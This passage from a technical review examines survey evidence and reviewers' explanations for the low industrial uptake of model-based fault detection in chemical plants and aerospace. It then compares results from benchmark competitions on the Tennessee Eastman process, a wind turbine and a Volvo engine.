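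Even the upper limit is somewhat uncertain, because the categories overlap. PCA could count as process data analytics, and a Kalman filter with an alarm attached could count as estimation and filtering. The questionnaire included a glossary, which may have helped, but a respondent who had seen one successful monitor still had to decide which technology to credit.

Venkatasubramanian and colleagues had observed that process engineers often use state estimators but seldom use them to diagnose faults. The lower figure for fault detection (48%, against 64% for estimation and filtering) is at most a hint that this is still true, because the two items cover different ranges of methods and the 48% includes detection that uses no estimator.

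A second difficulty is that the question was about impact in any sector. The published tables have one column for high impact, which seems to combine "high in several sectors" with "high in one sector". A member who had never seen fault detection in a refinery but knew that aircraft makers relied on it could honestly choose a high rating.

Of the 66 respondents, 34 had experience in the process industries, 14 in aerospace and 10 in automotive work, with some people counted in more than one group. Samad and colleagues break down the answers by sector for four technologies, but fault detection is not one of them. For robust control, the overall figure is 26%, but it is 9% among people from the process industries and 36% among people from aerospace. The figures for MPC are closer, at 59% for the process industries and 64% for aerospace.

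Fault detection could resemble either of them. The overall figure would still be 48% even if all 32 respondents without a process background gave it a high rating and none of the 34 with one did. That split is implausible, but the published total does not rule it out, and the claim of low adoption matters most for process plants.

### Who the respondents were

*IFAC Industry Committee* (Samad, 2018), a September presentation to IFAC's council, lists 36 of the committee's 77 members as working in industry, 37 in academia, 2 in government and 2 as retired. If the membership was the same in March, between 25 and 36 of the 66 respondents worked in industry, depending on which 11 members did not reply.

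The job titles may make this weakness in a survey of industrial practice look more serious than it is. According to the newsletter, the vast majority of members either worked in industry or had spent most of their careers there. Samad also compared people with industrial and academic experience and saw hardly any difference, although he based this on a partial review of the answers.

The way members joined the committee is harder to dismiss. Some had served on its pilot version, national member organisations nominated others, and still others joined because they had expressed interest at or after the 2017 world congress in Toulouse. Thirty-two of the 77 members represented IFAC's technical committees. The members know control research and care about its success. The sample could not have included a maintenance engineer at a fertiliser plant who has never heard of an observer, and there are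 probably many more such engineers than committee members.

The response rate was high, so the result is at least a good description of the committee. The share giving fault detection a high rating would have been 56% if all 11 missing members had done so, and 42% if none had. A higher response rate would not have made the committee more representative of the average plant.

### Impact ratings and actual use

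For MPC, a count of applications makes it possible to check how well such ratings track practice. Samad and colleagues cite a 2003 review by Qin and Badgwell that found several thousand MPC applications, mostly in refining, petrochemicals and chemicals, based on just five commercial products. Yet 15 years later, only 59% of the respondents with process experience said MPC had high impact, and 9% (three people) said it had low or no impact.

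Samad and colleagues conclude that control specialists are largely unaware of their own field's successes. They add that companies often don't disclose the control technology in successful products, either to keep it confidential or because they gain nothing by publishing. If specialists underrate MPC, which vendors sell openly, they could easily miss a residual alarm that a company's engineers wrote for their own compressors. The 48% may therefore be too low.

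Evidence about PID control suggests the opposite risk. PID received the best rating on the list, and nobody rated it "low" or "none". Desborough and Miller, two engineers at Honeywell, had earlier used plant data rather than opinions to classify about 26,000 PID controllers. They found 36% in open loop, meaning the controller was not using its measurement to adjust the plant. They also concluded that many installed controllers in the process industries, both PID and MPC, performed very poorly.

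The two findings are compatible. PID control has transformed industry even if a third of the controllers are idle on a given day, but a high impact rating evidently does not establish that the installed equipment is working. This matters for a fault monitor because operators can silence its alarms and keep producing, and an expert who remembers the successful installation may never hear that the alarms were silenced.

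### The committee's earlier survey

The committee had asked similar questions in its pilot phase. IFAC's *Survey-Apr2015* (2015) dates that questionnaire to April 2015, and Samad published the results in a magazine article in 2017. *The Industry-Academia split in Control Systems* (Thapliyal, 2019), a blog post that summarises the article, dates the survey to 2014 and says that 23 committee members replied, most of them from industry.

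Thapliyal reports that five technologies had ratings above 50%: PID, MPC, system identification, process data analytics and soft sensing (estimating quantities that no instrument measures directly). Nonlinear, adaptive, robust and hybrid control were at the bottom of the list. Fault detection is in neither group, so if the questionnaire included it, it must have come somewhere in the middle, as it did in 2018.

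Samad and colleagues describe the results of the two surveys as similar. The smaller, more industrial sample produced much the same ranking, which is some reassurance that academics did not skew the larger one. But the smaller sample had only 23 respondents, so one person changes a percentage by more than four points. Some people probably answered both surveys, since pilot members could stay on the committee. The two surveys cannot show whether fault detection gained or lost ground between them.

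### A survey of people who use monitoring

*The current state of control loop performance monitoring* (Bauer, Horch and colleagues, 2016) examines the subject from the users' side. Control loop performance monitoring means checking automatically whether a plant's feedback loops are working properly. A loop may oscillate because its valve sticks, for instance, or respond slowly because someone tuned it badly. According to Desborough and Miller, a continuous process plant typically has between 500 and 5,000 feedback controllers, so nobody can inspect them all by hand.

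Research on control loop performance monitoring dates from 1989, when Thomas Harris published a way of assessing control loops. His method compares the variance of the controlled variable with the lowest variance any feedback controller could have achieved, given the delay before the controller's action takes effect. Imperial College London's *Celebrating 25 years of control loop performance monitoring* describes how five researchers, one of them at the equipment maker ABB, set out in 2014 to review the field through interviews and a survey of industry experts.

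Bauer and colleagues asked much more relevant questions about fault detection: which methods companies use, which faults occur most often, and which of those faults the methods can detect. They also asked about organisation and implementation, because they suspected that poor access to data or the way a company divides responsibilities could make a monitoring method fail even if it works well on paper. IFAC's question about impact could not reveal any of this.

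However, the survey is limited as evidence on model-based fault detection because it concerns a related technique. Harris's index can be computed from a time series of the loop's output, without predicting each measurement from the plant's inputs, so it does not count as model-based fault detection under the definition used here. The survey also covers problems that may not be faults. A sticking valve is a fault, but a badly tuned controller may be working as designed.

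The other limit is that the respondents already used loop monitoring. Their answers show which methods survive in plants that have adopted it, but not how many plants have no monitoring. The respondents also do not represent companies that tried it and gave up, so their answers are weak evidence about why companies do not use it.

### What a decisive survey would have to ask

To test whether industry made little use of model-based fault detection, researchers should sample plants rather than experts. They would draw process units at random from a register of refineries, chemical works, power stations and similar plants, and ask the people who run each unit about that unit only. Units that don't use the method would then count as much as units where it succeeded, and the results could be separated by sector.

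The survey questions would need careful wording, because plants may use the technique without using its name. An engineer whose software raises an alarm on a tank's mass balance might well call it a leak check, and so might say that the plant has no "model-based fault detection". It would be better to ask whether any alarm depends on the difference between a measurement and a value calculated from other measurements, and then how the software calculates that value.

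The question "Do you use it?" is also too coarse, because a yes could refer to a trial, a pilot or a monitor in routine service. Respondents should say which of these applies, who last updated the model and when, and how many alarms operators acted on in the past month. Those at plants without such a monitor should say whether anyone considered one, tried one or switched one off. Low adoption could mean that engineers looked at the method and rejected it, as "passed over" suggests, but it could equally mean that they never came across it.

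Surveys should include a separate question about plants that run MPC. These plants already have a dynamic model of the process, and the controller normally compares its predictions with the measurements to correct them. If few of these plants attach an alarm to the difference, the initial cost of building a model cannot fully explain low adoption. If many do, the premise that adoption is low becomes doubtful, at least for the units where MPC runs.

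The sample would have to be larger than the committee's. If 3 out of 66 randomly chosen plants had a model-based monitor in routine service, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from about 2% to about 13%. That range is too wide to tell whether such monitors are very rare or have an established use in a minority of plants. If 20 out of 400 plants had one, the interval would run from about 3% to 8%.

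Researchers could check some of the answers against plant records, the way Desborough and Miller examined controllers. An alarm system's configuration lists the alarms and whether each is enabled, and its log records how often each went off. Companies might refuse access for the same reasons they do not publish their successes, but a few dozen willing plants would be enough to show how closely the engineers' answers match what is running.

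## Reasons given by engineers and reviewers

None of the surveys asked engineers why their plants did not use model-based fault detection. The published explanations come from a few specialists who reviewed the methods or tried to put them into use.

The fullest account for chemical plants is the 2003 review by Venkatasubramanian and colleagues. Three of its four authors worked at universities and the fourth at the oil company BP. *Abnormal Events Management in Complex Process Plants*, also by Venkatasubramanian, is a shorter version with a list of practical obstacles. It adds some detail but isn't an independent opinion.

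The main source for aerospace is Ali Zolghadri, a control researcher at the University of Bordeaux who has developed monitors with Airbus. In *The Challenge of Advanced Model-Based FDIR Techniques for Aerospace Systems* (2013), he wrote that, as far as he knew, very few aircraft or spacecraft in service as of 2011 used modern model-based methods of fault detection, identification and recovery (FDIR). In *Turning model-based FDIR theory into practice for aerospace and flight-critical systems* (2017), he still saw few real applications apart from the Kalman filter in navigation, although one of his own monitors was by then flying on the Airbus A350.

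The other aerospace account comes from a workshop at Airbus in Toulouse in October 2012, attended by 55 people from universities, companies and public agencies. Marcos (2013) wrote up the conclusions in *Report on EU/IEEE-CSS Workshop on Industrial and Academic Experience* and took sole responsibility for them. He worked for Deimos Space, the company that led ADDSAFE, a European project to test model-based detection on Airbus flight controls. Zolghadri's group was a partner in that project, and Zolghadri also spoke at the workshop, so agreement between him and Marcos is not independent confirmation.

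That leaves two independent groups, one for each industry. The table sorts their reasons.

| Reason | Chemical plants | Aerospace | Figures offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling cost | Yes | Partly: models exist, but companies guard them | None |
| Fragility | Yes | Yes | Simulator trials, mostly favourable to the methods |
| Tuning and upkeep | Yes, mainly upkeep | Yes, mainly tuning | None |
| Certification | Not listed | Yes | Size of one test team |
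| Adequate existing methods | No, they argue the reverse | Yes | An estimate of losses from poor handling of faults |
| Research incentives | Not listed | Yes | Numbers of papers |

All of these people had worked on fault detection themselves. An engineer who looked at observers briefly and went back to limit alarms would have had no reason to write a paper about it, and may have rejected observers for different reasons.

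### The cost of a model

Venkatasubramanian and colleagues write that an accurate model is often "very difficult even impractical" to develop because the process is complex and nonlinear, it has many variables, and good data are lacking. They say this difficulty limits the usefulness of the model-based approach in real plants and partly explains why chemical engineers seldom used observers to diagnose faults.

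The difficulty varies with the kind of model. First-principles models, which engineers derive from balances of mass, energy and momentum, are hard to write, and around 2003 they were often too slow to run alongside the plant. Most of the research instead used black-box models, which engineers fit to recorded inputs and outputs. These take less work, but their coefficients have no physical meaning, so engineers cannot tell from a changed coefficient which component to inspect.

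The complaint about computing applies less now. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues already expected faster computers to help when they wrote their review, and a monitor that Zolghadri later tested at Airbus used about 0.1% of the flight control computer's processor time, though its model was very small. But faster processors do little to reduce the labour of building a model. The reviewers give no figure for the hours or money a model took, so it is hard to say how large an obstacle this labour was.

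Plants that run model-predictive control (MPC) already have a dynamic model, so adding a residual alarm would need little extra modelling. This is the best reason to doubt that modelling cost fully explains why industry made little use of model-based fault detection.

Part of the reason is that a controller can tolerate a worse model than a monitor can. Suppose the model predicts that opening a steam valve by a certain amount raises a temperature by 20 degrees, and the true figure is 18. The controller corrects the 2-degree shortfall by opening the valve a little further. The monitor, however, computes a residual of 2 degrees even when the plant is healthy, so its threshold has to be higher than that. The same model may therefore be good enough for control but too crude for detecting small faults. The reviewers do not establish how often this happens in practice.

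Aerospace manufacturers already have good models. Marcos reports that they developed these over many years at great expense, regard them as critical to their business and release only simplified versions. He thinks companies are often overprotective. He also criticises academics, who tend to consider modelling a minor contribution and to hold the company responsible for any problem with the model. All this hinders outside researchers, but it does not explain why a manufacturer with a good model would not use it for its own monitors.

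Advocates of models reply that the effort is worth it. According to *Process fault diagnosis with model- and knowledge-based approaches*, reliable and interpretable diagnosis remains a challenge, and many researchers agree that better modelling and use of process knowledge might be the key. That may be right, but the benefit of a model does not reduce the effort of building one.

### Fragility

Most of the methods in the 2003 review assume a linear plant, so an engineer has to linearise a nonlinear one around an operating point. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues also found that the parity-equation methods they discussed did not cover large drifts in process parameters, such as the fouling of a heat exchanger, a common problem in chemical plants. None of these methods dealt with significant uncertainty in multiplicative faults, where a fixed threshold does badly, as the algebra of modelling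 error shows.

Venkatasubramanian and colleagues place faults that nobody modelled in advance outside the scope of diagnosis, but they also want a diagnostic system to recognise when a fault is new. Detecting an unforeseen fault is easier than identifying it. Any unexplained loss of water upsets the tank's mass balance, whether or not the designer foresaw the cause, but the imbalance doesn't show what the cause is. Models do have an advantage over plant records, which contain few examples of abnormal operation, because an engineer with a good dynamic model can simulate faults that the plant has never had.

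Zolghadri writes that academics greatly underestimate the problem of rare conditions in aerospace. He says that good average performance is necessary, but an aircraft maker judges a monitor by how it performs in extreme and unusual flight situations, where many academic designs do poorly. A monitor also has to cope when the flight control computer resets, when a flight parameter is missing, or when the control surfaces have hardly moved for some time and the data contain little information. He does not name the designs that did poorly or say how often they failed.

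ADDSAFE did produce figures, and they are kinder to the methods. Marcos describes how Deimos tested the project's designs in 2,200 simulations of an Airbus aircraft model, 1,200 of them without a fault and 1,000 with one:

- All but one of the designs raised no false alarms.
- All but four detected every fault well within the time allowed.
- The worst rate of missed faults was 0.3%, which the project considered acceptable.

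Testing at Airbus's own facilities is expensive, so the project had planned to take only two designs there, but the results were good enough that it took five. The engineers tested them in severe manoeuvres, in crosswinds and with an engine out. Marcos calls the outcome very promising from an industrial point of view.

So not all model-based monitors are fragile, but the simulations cannot rule out the rare failures that worry aircraft makers. If a design raises no false alarm in 1,200 independent runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in 400 runs, at 95% confidence. If each run corresponded to one flight, a fleet making 1,000 flights a day could have two or three false alarms daily. A simulator also includes only the unusual conditions its builders thought of.

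### Tuning and upkeep

This reason has the broadest support because both industries give it, though they emphasise different parts of it. In aerospace the difficulty is mostly tuning. Zolghadri observes that many designs come without clear instructions for choosing their parameters, and that a rudimentary method the end user has mastered may work better than a complex one they cannot tune. In his 2013 paper he had asked for a few high-level parameters that non-experts could set. Marcos reports that industry similarly asks for a step-by-step design procedure, a transparent engineering process and tuning rules based on physical quantities.

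The tank's observer has one gain, and an engineer can quickly learn that a smaller gain gives a larger but slower residual. An observer with five states and three sensors has fifteen gains, which are harder to tune by hand. Design software can choose them all by optimising a single criterion, but someone still has to choose the criterion, and its weights may not correspond to anything the engineer can measure on the aircraft.

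Another problem in chemical plants is that the process changes after the monitor goes into service. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues mention retrofits, shifts in demand that alter production rates, and raw materials of varying quality. The monitor has to account for all of these changes, and Venkatasubramanian lists the effort and expertise needed to maintain such systems among the obstacles. An aircraft maker can spread the cost of one design over every aircraft of a type, and Zolghadri wants methods that carry over from one control surface or aircraft to another without substantial changes. A model of one refinery's distillation column is unlikely to fit another's without a good deal of work. Upkeep could therefore be a much bigger deterrent in process plants than in aviation, even if the algorithms are identical.

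Venkatasubramanian also wants a diagnostic system to explain how a fault arose and spread, because operators will not find it credible otherwise. A residual alone does not provide that explanation. An operator who learns that residual 14 has crossed its threshold still has to work out which valve to check.

Hardly anyone has measured how much work tuning and upkeep take. The closest thing to evidence is a remark in the workshop report. According to Marcos, Airbus still regarded the methods as quite complex even after seeing the designs work in trials on its own equipment, and their transfer to industry depended on a better understanding of them.

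But engineers do accept difficult tuning when the benefit is large enough. A Kalman filter needs estimates of the noise in the process and in every sensor, which are often hard to obtain. Yet Zolghadri calls it the standard approach in the aerospace industry for combining navigation sensors. Perhaps this is because a navigation system needs some such estimator, whereas a fault monitor usually competes with a simpler method that already works.

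### Certification

Marcos sums up the industry's position as "No certification, no flight." Certification depends on written standards and on engineers' experience, which is hard to put into rules and which outsiders cannot look up. The academics at the workshop did not want to become certification experts and asked companies for a short, clear list of the most critical constraints.

Zolghadri calls certification a major barrier, particularly for a technique structured differently from the one in service. Structural changes to existing systems can take several years of verification and validation. Marcos adds that a single test campaign at Airbus can involve up to 20 engineers. These remarks make it plausible that certification is expensive, but neither author compares its cost with that of certifying a simpler monitor.

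Fault detection should be easier to certify than fault-tolerant control, which changes the control laws. Zolghadri points out that a detector runs beside the control loop and cannot destabilise it, but he adds that this depends on what the rest of the system does with the alarm. On an Airbus, when the monitor detects that a control surface is moving on its own, the system deactivates the actuator's servo control or takes the computer out of action. A false alarm would therefore disable working equipment. Certification does not rule out such monitors, however, since the A350 monitor received it.

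These reasons explain little about the low uptake in refineries. Venkatasubramanian does not list certification among the obstacles in chemical plants, and he presents regulation as a reason to want better diagnosis. American rules require major chemical sites to analyse their process hazards, and he considers automated support for operators useful both for that analysis and for handling faults.

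### Were existing methods good enough?

Zolghadri gives the lack of a clear need as one of his main reasons. Aerospace companies adopt a new technique only if it offers a benefit in cost or performance that conventional techniques cannot. Marcos likewise begins his list with the trade-off between cost and effectiveness.

The standard example is the runaway, in which a control surface such as an elevator moves without a command and may continue until it hits its stop. In his 2013 paper, Zolghadri says that the simple check already in use covers enough of these faults and raises no false alarms. A replacement would have to improve either detection or robustness without worsening the other.

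Zolghadri also thinks researchers promoted the wrong benefit. Many early papers opened with the claim that duplicate sensors and actuators are heavy and expensive, and that models should replace them. He considers this very misleading for aerospace vehicles, where models can supplement physical redundancy but not replace it. If the duplicates have to stay, a model-based monitor saves no hardware and needs some other benefit to justify it.

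If the monitor catches a control surface runaway earlier, the surface moves less and puts a smaller load on the airframe. Designers can then make the structure lighter, so the aircraft burns less fuel. Marcos says that academics had not known about this important argument until recently. The existing check could be adequate for older aircraft but too slow for a lighter one.

The simple check is itself closer to the model-based methods than the word "conventional" suggests. Zolghadri gives its formula as

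$$\varepsilon = i - K\,(u - y),$$

where $i$ is the current measured at the servo valve, $u$ the commanded position of the surface, $y$ its measured position and $K$ the gain of the servo control. A separate channel of the computer obtains $u$ and $y$ from its own sensors, and an alarm goes off if $\varepsilon$ stays above a threshold for long enough. This is a residual. But the formula $K(u - y)$ repeats the controller's calculation and does not describe how the surface responds, so the check has more in common with duplicate computers than with an observer. A slightly looser definition of "model-based" would make every aircraft with this check a user of the technique.

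For chemical plants, the reviewers disagree that existing methods were adequate. According to Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, the petrochemical industry rated the handling of abnormal events as its number one problem. But the annual losses they cite, 20 billion dollars, cover everything that can go wrong once a plant leaves normal operation, including wrong responses to correct alarms. They also attribute about 70% of industrial accidents to human error, and an operator who misreads an alarm may still misread it if it comes sooner. The 20 billion is therefore at best an upper limit on what better detection could have saved the industry each year, and the real saving might be much smaller.

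*A review of process fault detection and diagnosis Part III* (2003) compares the families of methods against ten desirable properties, including speed, robustness, adaptability and low modelling effort. No single method has all ten, and the review recommends hybrid systems in which one method makes up for another's weaknesses. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues see an advantage in quantitative models because the designer has some control over how the residuals behave, but their review gives plant managers no clear instruction to replace existing alarms with observers.

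### Research incentives and published applications

Aerospace engineers grade the maturity of a technology from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system proven in operation). Zolghadri places academic work at levels 1 to 3 and industrial work at 6 to 9. He calls levels 4 and 5, where somebody has to make the method work in realistic conditions, a "death valley". Universities reward publications, but work at these levels is slow and risky and yields few of them. Disputes over confidentiality and ownership can delay those papers further.

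His main evidence is the size of the literature. In his 2013 paper he counted around 4,000 papers on fault detection and diagnosis published over the previous decade, across all fields of engineering. Having so many papers and so few monitors in service is consistent with his explanation, but also with a lack of demand.

Research incentives also cannot explain why companies did not finish the work themselves. Marcos reports that when Airbus became interested in the ADDSAFE designs, it paid for an additional test campaign itself. A company that badly needed a method would presumably do the same without waiting for a university. Both aerospace authors worked on joint projects between universities and industry, and Zolghadri recommends larger ones. They may well be right, but research incentives are the reason on the list that I expect researchers to overrate.

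The usual counter-argument to these reasons is that many applications have been published. Isermann and Ballé surveyed published applications in 1997. *Fault diagnosis methods and their applications in the process industry* refers to a large number that Isermann reviewed in 2011 and Patton and others reviewed in 2000. Zolghadri says a simple keyword search finds hundreds of successful demonstrations in aerospace. He still finds few applications, because he counts only marketable technologies that can bring economic benefits.

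The incentives he describes would also inflate any count of publications. Researchers publish when a method first works, and they rarely write a second paper to report that a plant has switched it off. The chemical examples that Venkatasubramanian and colleagues cite illustrate the problem:

- Watanabe and Himmelblau combined an observer with a least-squares fit to identify faults in a chemical reactor, and it was faster than an extended Kalman filter, the version of that filter for nonlinear systems.
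- Gertler and Luo illustrated a way of choosing parity equations on a distillation column.
- Huang and others applied an extended Kalman filter to a case study of a catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products.
- Dash and others compared three unknown-input observers on a stirred-tank reactor, using simulations.

A count of publications would record four applications to chemical processes, but the reviewers don't mention operators relying on the monitor in daily production in any of the four. Even Zolghadri, who had a monitor in airline service, used a different one as the worked example in his 2017 paper, and that one had only reached level 5.

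## How the methods compare on shared benchmarks

If model-based monitors are as fragile as the reviewers say, they should do worse than statistical monitors on the same faults. Several research groups have published benchmarks that could test this, and anyone can try a method on them. Each consists of a simulated or real machine, a list of faults and some performance measures. The results do not show that model-based methods are worse at detecting faults, but very few of them compare an observer with a statistical monitor on the same plant.

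### The Tennessee Eastman process

The main benchmark for chemical plants is the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated plant that Downs and Vogel published in 1993. Researchers test their methods on 21 standard faults, including sudden changes in feed composition, random variation in cooling water temperature, a slow drift in reaction kinetics, and sticking valves. Five have no stated cause.

In *Process monitoring using causal map and multivariate statistics*, Chiang and Braatz (2002) combined statistics with engineering knowledge to monitor this plant. One part of their method compares the recent distribution, mean and range of each variable with past values. The other part uses an engineer's map of which variables influence which others, and computes a $T^2$ statistic for each cause and its effect to check whether the two still vary together as usual.

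The combined method missed 14.4% of the faulty samples, averaged over the 21 faults, compared with 16.6% for its first part alone and 20.8% for its second. It also raised false alarms on 4.6% of healthy samples, which would be 22 a day at one sample every three minutes. Three faults account for most of the misses: two disturbances in the temperature of one feed, and a sticking valve on the condenser's cooling water. The method missed 75% to 89% of the samples with these faults, but about 3% on average for the other 18. Chiang and Braatz report that the combined method outperformed PCA.

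None of this counts as model-based detection under the definition used here. The causal map shows that one variable affects another but not by how much, so it cannot predict a measurement. The results therefore give no evidence of how an observer would have performed.

Observers are probably missing from most other comparisons on this plant too. Melo, Câmara and Pinto (2024), in *Data-Driven Process Monitoring and Fault Diagnosis*, describe latent-variable statistics, the family that includes PCA, as the prevailing approach to process monitoring since the 1990s. They suspect this is partly a historical bias, since other methods can also handle strongly correlated variables. If so, the shortage of observers on the main chemical benchmark reflects what chemical engineers were used to and isn't evidence that observers failed there.

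### The sugar factory valve and NASA's power system

The DAMADICS benchmark covers valves and actuators in a sugar factory in Lublin, Poland. Warsaw University of Technology's *Damadics Benchmark* provides a simulator, recordings from the factory, and rules on which tests to run and which performance measures to calculate.

Researchers have tried both kinds of method on it. CS2AC-UPC, a control group at the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, lists a 2006 paper on interval observers, a set-based method, among its publications. Other groups have used spectral analysis, outlier detection and combinations of classifiers. But each group tested its own method on cases it could study beforehand, so the published results are a poor basis for ranking the methods.

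A diagnosis competition has also used NASA's ADAPT testbed, which reproduces the electrical power system of an aerospace vehicle. In *Analysis of fault isolation assumptions when comparing model-based design approaches*, Jung, Khorasgani and colleagues object that benchmark studies of this kind compare performance figures without explaining why the methods differ. They then look for an explanation in the results of a competition on wind turbines.

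### The wind-turbine competition

Wind turbines of the time often shut down and waited for service even after simple faults, and better detection might have kept them running. Odgaard, Stoustrup and Kinnaert, in *Fault Tolerant Control of Wind Turbines*, therefore published a simulated three-bladed turbine with faults in its sensors, actuators and drive train. Odgaard and Stoustrup (2012), in *Results of a wind turbine FDI competition*, compared five of the methods that researchers had designed for it:

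- **Support vector machine:** a classifier trained on data with and without faults.
- **Estimator bank:** one estimator to detect faults and one for each fault to identify it, all built from the supplied model and its parameters.
- **Counters:** residuals from parity equations, Kalman filters and duplicate sensors, with a counter that rises while a residual exceeds its threshold and falls otherwise.
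- **Observer and Kalman filters:** residuals followed by statistical tests.
- **Automatic design:** software that generates many possible residuals from the model and selects the most suitable.

The last four are model-based, though some also use the turbine's duplicate sensors. The entrants knew when each fault would occur in the original test. Odgaard and Stoustrup then ran six more tests in which the same faults came 100 seconds later or up to 500 seconds earlier, when the wind speed was different. The table gives averages over all seven tests. The last column uses the ranking that Jung and colleagues report, which covers only the first three places.

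| Entry | Delay, stuck pitch sensor | Missed, pitch sensor reading 20% high | Delay, loss of hydraulic pressure | Most false alarms for any one fault | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.02 s | 56% | Never detected | 0 | 1 |
| Estimator bank | 0.02 s | 56% | 11.3 s | 117 | 2 |
| Counters | 0.03 s | 67% | 11.8 s | 22 | 3 |
| Observer and Kalman filters | 10.3 s | 0% | 23.8 s | 2.3 | – |
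| Automatic design | 0.04 s | 0% | 15.5 s | 3.7 | – |

The support vector machine won and raised no false alarms, but it detected only sensor faults and, in the original test, an offset in the generator torque. It missed every loss of hydraulic pressure and every case of air in the hydraulic oil, both of which change how fast the blades turn to a new angle. All four model-based entries detected both faults in every test.

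The estimator bank raised 117 false alarms, but its designers had entered a preliminary version. It used a linear model and had no adaptive threshold, although their general method includes one. The false alarms may reflect these shortcuts more than any fragility in the approach itself.

The effect of some faults, such as the miscalibrated pitch sensor, depends on operating conditions. At low wind speeds the blade angle is small, so a 20% error is small too, and three of the five entries missed this fault more than half the time. The automatic design and the observer with Kalman filters each caught it in all seven tests, but neither finished in the top three. All five entries detected the torque offset only in the original test, and none covered the last fault on the list, a change in drive-train friction.

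Jung and colleagues found that all five entries assumed that the list of possible faults was complete. All except the automatic design also assumed, at least in part, that only one fault would occur at a time. Only the support vector machine assumed that the faults in its training data were representative of later ones. These assumptions were mostly true in the competition, so they did little harm to the entrants' results. The automatic design made the fewest assumptions, and Odgaard and Stoustrup found that it did relatively better than the others as the faults moved further from their original times. I give that finding more weight than the ranking, because plant operators cannot choose when faults occur.

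### Linköping's engine benchmark

Unlike a simulator, a real engine does not follow its model's equations exactly. For *A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data* (2025), Jung, Frisk and colleagues took measurements from a four-cylinder Volvo engine on a test bench as it ran through a standard half-hour driving cycle. They made one of three sensors read between 20% too low and 15% too high, or opened a leak in the intake manifold. Entrants received four hours of recordings and a physical model with 94 equations, but not the model's parameter values.

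Six teams entered the competition, which was part of the 2024 SAFEPROCESS symposium. The organisers kept the test recordings and the exact performance measures secret until afterwards, so nobody could tune a method to them. "Correct fault ranked first" in the table refers only to faults the entry detected.

| Entry | False alarms | Faults detected | Correct fault ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 87.3% | 50.1% |
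| 2 | 0.0% | 83.1% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 41.6% | 84.5% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 97.2% | 68.0% |
| 5 | 69.5% | 87.4% | 37.2% |
| 6 | 63.8% | 78.6% | 42.3% |

The detection rates are fairly similar, but the false-alarm rates range from zero to almost 70%. Entries 2 and 4 did best overall. Entry 2 fitted small models to parts of the engine and recognised faults from changes in their parameters, much as in parameter estimation. Entry 4 compared the measurements with a model of the healthy engine. Entry 6 used autoencoders, neural networks that compress the measurements and then reconstruct them, and a poor reconstruction suggests a fault. Its designers concluded that the engine was too complex for this approach with so little data, and recommended adding knowledge of how the engine works.

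This is encouraging for methods that model how the engine's signals depend on each other. It is much weaker evidence about models derived from physics, since Jung and colleagues report that the entrants made only limited use of the one supplied. Entry 1, for instance, predicted signals from one another with twelve neural networks and one linear regression. The teams were given the equations but mostly chose to fit their own models. Estimating the missing parameters may have been too much work, which would support the complaint about modelling cost, or the teams may have been more interested in machine learning.

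The organisers think the false alarms came mainly from differences in air pressure and temperature between recordings, which affect how the engine behaves. Entry 6's results fit that explanation. In 21 of the 25 drives, Entry 6 classified either more than 90% or less than 10% of the healthy samples as faulty. Random sensor noise would have produced more rates in between. A difference in the weather lasts for the whole drive, so averaging does not remove it, just as averaging does not remove the flow meters' constant error.

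The entries were also worse at identifying faults that differed from those in the training data. Identification suffered most for the two sensors whose training data contained errors in only one direction. A physical equation would apply equally to a sensor that reads high and one that reads low.

### The 2025 engine competition

A second competition, at the 2025 conference on principles of diagnosis, used the same engine. The winners, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, combined a statistical detector with some physics in *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships*. An autoencoder trained on healthy drives checked each new sample, and an alarm went off if it classified at least 80% of the samples in the last seven seconds as faulty.

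Coursey and colleagues used physics only after the alarm, to identify the fault. They used the supplied model to find out which variables appear in each equation, and this does not require the missing parameters. They then picked four small groups of equations, each with enough redundancy for a check. For each group, they trained a small neural network to predict one signal from the others, and a classifier identified the fault from the four prediction errors. An engineer who knows what is connected to what but has no time to calibrate a full model could do something similar.

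On the recordings the entrants had received, the method detected 87% of faulty samples and raised no false alarms. When the organisers then tested it on a new driving cycle, it detected 100% of faulty samples but also raised many false alarms, because the autoencoder did not transfer to the new driving conditions.

The 100% is less impressive than it looks because the alarm, once triggered, stays on until the end of the drive, so a false alarm before the fault also counts as a detection after it. The scoring was also lenient. It averaged the share of healthy samples without an alarm, the share of faulty samples with one, and the average probability given to the correct fault, which was 66.2% on the new cycle. A monitor permanently in alarm, which no plant would keep switched on, would still have scored about 55% if it matched that 66.2%.

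### How benchmarks bias the comparison

In the wind-turbine competition, entrants could build their observers from the simulator's own equations and parameters, so the observers had much less modelling error than they would on a real turbine. Simulators also help statistical methods, because entrants can generate as much training data as they like, as Jung and colleagues note in their engine paper. Observers probably benefit more, since modelling error is their main weakness. The competition's organisers reduced this advantage somewhat by providing a fault-free run from a more advanced simulation, which entrants could use to check for false alarms.

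The engine benchmark avoids the problem by using real measurements. But neither engine competition ran a fair test of the textbook method, which would compare an observer based on an imperfect physical model with PCA on the same real plant.

Benchmarks with deliberate, labelled faults favour classifiers, which can learn what each fault looks like from labelled examples. Real plants have few such examples. The 2025 competition also covered a steam line and a rocket engine, and there too the organisers injected all the faults themselves.

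Benchmarks also understate the problem of false alarms, because faults are so common in them. In the engine tests, each fault began about two minutes into a half-hour drive and lasted until the end. At entry 1's rates, more than 99% of the samples that raise an alarm in such a drive are faulty. If a fault were present only 1% of the time, about 90% of the samples that raise an alarm would be false alarms at the same rates. The high share of faulty samples in benchmarks therefore favours sensitive monitors of every kind over cautious ones.

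Methods that learn from past data have an advantage when operating conditions vary little, because the test data then resemble the data they learned from. The 2024 engine competition used a single driving cycle, and the autoencoder that won in 2025 performed poorly once the cycle changed. Coursey and colleagues had removed air pressure and air temperature from the autoencoder's inputs because it reconstructed them poorly. A physical model can use both as known inputs, so it should cope better with changes in the weather, although the competitions did not test this.

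Teams in a competition do not have to maintain their monitors as the plant changes. This favours the method that needs the most maintenance, which in a process plant is probably the observer with a detailed physical model. A PCA monitor also needs retraining when the plant changes, but that is probably less work than revising a physical model. The comparisons describe what each team built but not how many hours it took, so they cannot settle the argument about modelling effort. A future benchmark could modify the plant halfway through and record how long each team needs to get its monitor working again.

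## Limit alarms and multivariate statistics in working plants

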